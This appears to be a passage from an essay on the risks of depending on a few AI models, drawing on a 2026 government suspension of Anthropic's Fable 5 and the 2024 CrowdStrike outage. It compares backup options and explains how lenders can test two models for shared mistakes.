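The shutdown shows that a single order can take a model away from customers worldwide within hours. It is poor evidence about what would happen if customers lost a model they had relied on for two years, or all of one developer's models at once. Hua's figures also don't cover the organizations that used Mythos 5. Those organizations may have lost more, since Anthropic claims that no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

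### Carney's warning and the reactions abroad

Two days after the order, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown was "something that can happen with over-reliance on certain models". Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, compared the shutdown with that crisis. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said, and he called for "redundancy and diversity", as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported. He also said that it is never a good idea to have only one option, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

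In banking, model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong. Before 2008, many banks and rating agencies used models that underestimated how many mortgages could default together. Those models were wrong but still available, whereas in June 2026 customers couldn't use Fable 5 at all. Carney's comparison therefore describes a real danger of relying on a few models, but a different one from what had just happened. Of his two remedies, redundancy provides a spare when a model becomes unavailable, while diversity helps when a model is wrong, because the other models make different mistakes.

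Accounts of the European reaction differ in tone. Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports alarm among European and Canadian leaders that American rules could cut off their projects. The AZB's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 After US Security Concerns* describes European officials as cautious and as continuing existing talks about depending less on foreign suppliers.

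In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya published a guide to the affair, *Who pulls the plug* (2026), within two days. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. But they doubt that most countries could build their own leading models. The cost of training one at least doubles each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power needed. They suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, share development costs with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

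The policy changes that followed mostly concerned the US government and the developers. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models to test before release. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Such checks should make it less likely that a government recalls a model after customers have begun to use it, but they also give one government more say over what everyone can buy.

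There was more advice to customers than evidence that they changed their behavior. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told companies to consider export controls when they buy AI. In a July 2026 post, the blogger Simon Willison said he thought OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to Fable 5. By then, however, the uncertainty was largely about which subscriptions would include the model.

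### A failure that everyone noticed

The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows how much more harm an outage can do when customers have no replacement ready. CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a faulty update that made its software look for a 21st item of data where there were only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down. These were fewer than 1% of all machines running Windows, but hospitals still postponed appointments and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

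CrowdStrike found the faulty file and withdrew it in 78 minutes. But someone generally had to restart each crashed computer in a special mode and delete the file, so some organizations took days to recover. The company later began sending such updates to a few customers first. Computers with other firms' security software kept working, which is a good reason not to buy everything from one supplier.

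Relying on one supplier can also make repairs quicker. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on computers it controls or rents, so it could change the filter for all customers itself. If thousands of companies had been running their own copies of an open-weight model, each would have had to install the change, and some would never have done so. But a central repair can begin only when someone knows that something is wrong, as customers did immediately in both June 2026 and July 2024.

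### A model that keeps working and is wrong

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that financial firms' plans for keeping services running are designed for outages, but that AI models often fail while still running. In Shelby's example, a lender begins to serve a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time, but the scores become less accurate because the model suits the old customers. The service is "continuously available and continuously wrong", and monitors that check only whether it is running detect no problem. The same can happen when a developer changes a model without telling the firms that use it.

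How long such a failure lasts depends on whether users can see that the answers are bad. Hua mentions a fault that lowered the quality of Anthropic's coding tool for several days in April 2026. Anthropic published an explanation within a week of the fault's first appearance. Programmers find out quickly when code doesn't run, and they complain. A lender that wrongly rejects people gets much less evidence, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. If its competitors use the same model, they probably reject the same people and don't find out either.

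An automatic backup can hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. If a recruitment firm's software switches to an older model whenever the main one is unavailable, a different model screens the applications, perhaps with a different blind spot. A programmer may notice that the answers have changed, but the recruitment firm may have nobody who reads them closely enough to notice.

### Whether a second provider solves both problems

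The table shows which backups would help a company outside the United States with four kinds of failure.

| Backup | Reseller's computers fail | Order suspends one model | US cuts off foreign users of all its models | Main model misjudges cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from a second reseller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Older model from the same developer and reseller | No | Yes | No | Partly |
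| Another US developer's model on another cloud | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Open-weight model on the company's own computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Staff who can still do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A second American provider would have been a good backup in June 2026, but it would be little help if the government restricted several developers at once. The preview of GPT-5.6 shows that the government's interest isn't limited to Anthropic. An open-weight model that a company has already downloaded will keep running, though Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments may restrict such models too.

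How well a backup performs depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026. In a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards switched off. A company that uses AI to test its own defences would lose a lot by switching to K3, but one that uses AI to summarize meetings might not notice the difference.

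The last column is marked "partly" because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. A backup also corrects nothing while it is idle. Suppose a lender's main model decides 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong, and a second model would also get 500 wrong, with 300 mistakes in common. If the lender uses the second model only during outages, the second model catches none of the main model's errors. If the lender runs both and has staff examine the 400 cases where they disagree, the staff can correct 200 of the main model's errors. The other 300 remain, and those decisions look correct because both models agree on them.

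The lender should switch off its main model for a full working day, without warning the staff, to find out how it would cope with an outage. It could then measure how many applications the staff processed, how many they got wrong, and what the day cost. Shelby argues that a fallback protects a firm only if the firm pays for it and practises using it. He gives the example of a company that uses an AI assistant to answer customers, with its call centre as the backup. If the company cuts the call centre's staff to save money, the backup may disappear while the plan still lists it.

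Even a successful drill can't show what would happen if every other customer switched on the same day, when the second provider might not have enough computers for all of them. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic limited subscribers' use of it, and an Anthropic engineer said the model would rejoin standard plans when "capacity allows". A company that couldn't tolerate a delay would have to pay its second provider to reserve capacity.

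Testing for shared mistakes requires cases whose right answers don't come from the models. The lender could have experienced staff examine a random 200 of the 9,600 applications on which its two models agree. They should find about six errors, enough to show that the models can agree and still be wrong. But if ten of the 300 shared errors involve applicants with foreign diplomas, the sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of those ten. The lender should therefore also test both models on past applications from unusual borrowers, using cases where it knows whether the loan was repaid.

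The lender would have to repeat these tests regularly because, as Shelby concedes, an outside supplier may change a model without notice. It also can't learn anything from past loans about the kinds of people it has always turned away, so it would have to lend small sums to a few of them, much as Bana advises employers to let some rejected applicants past the screen.
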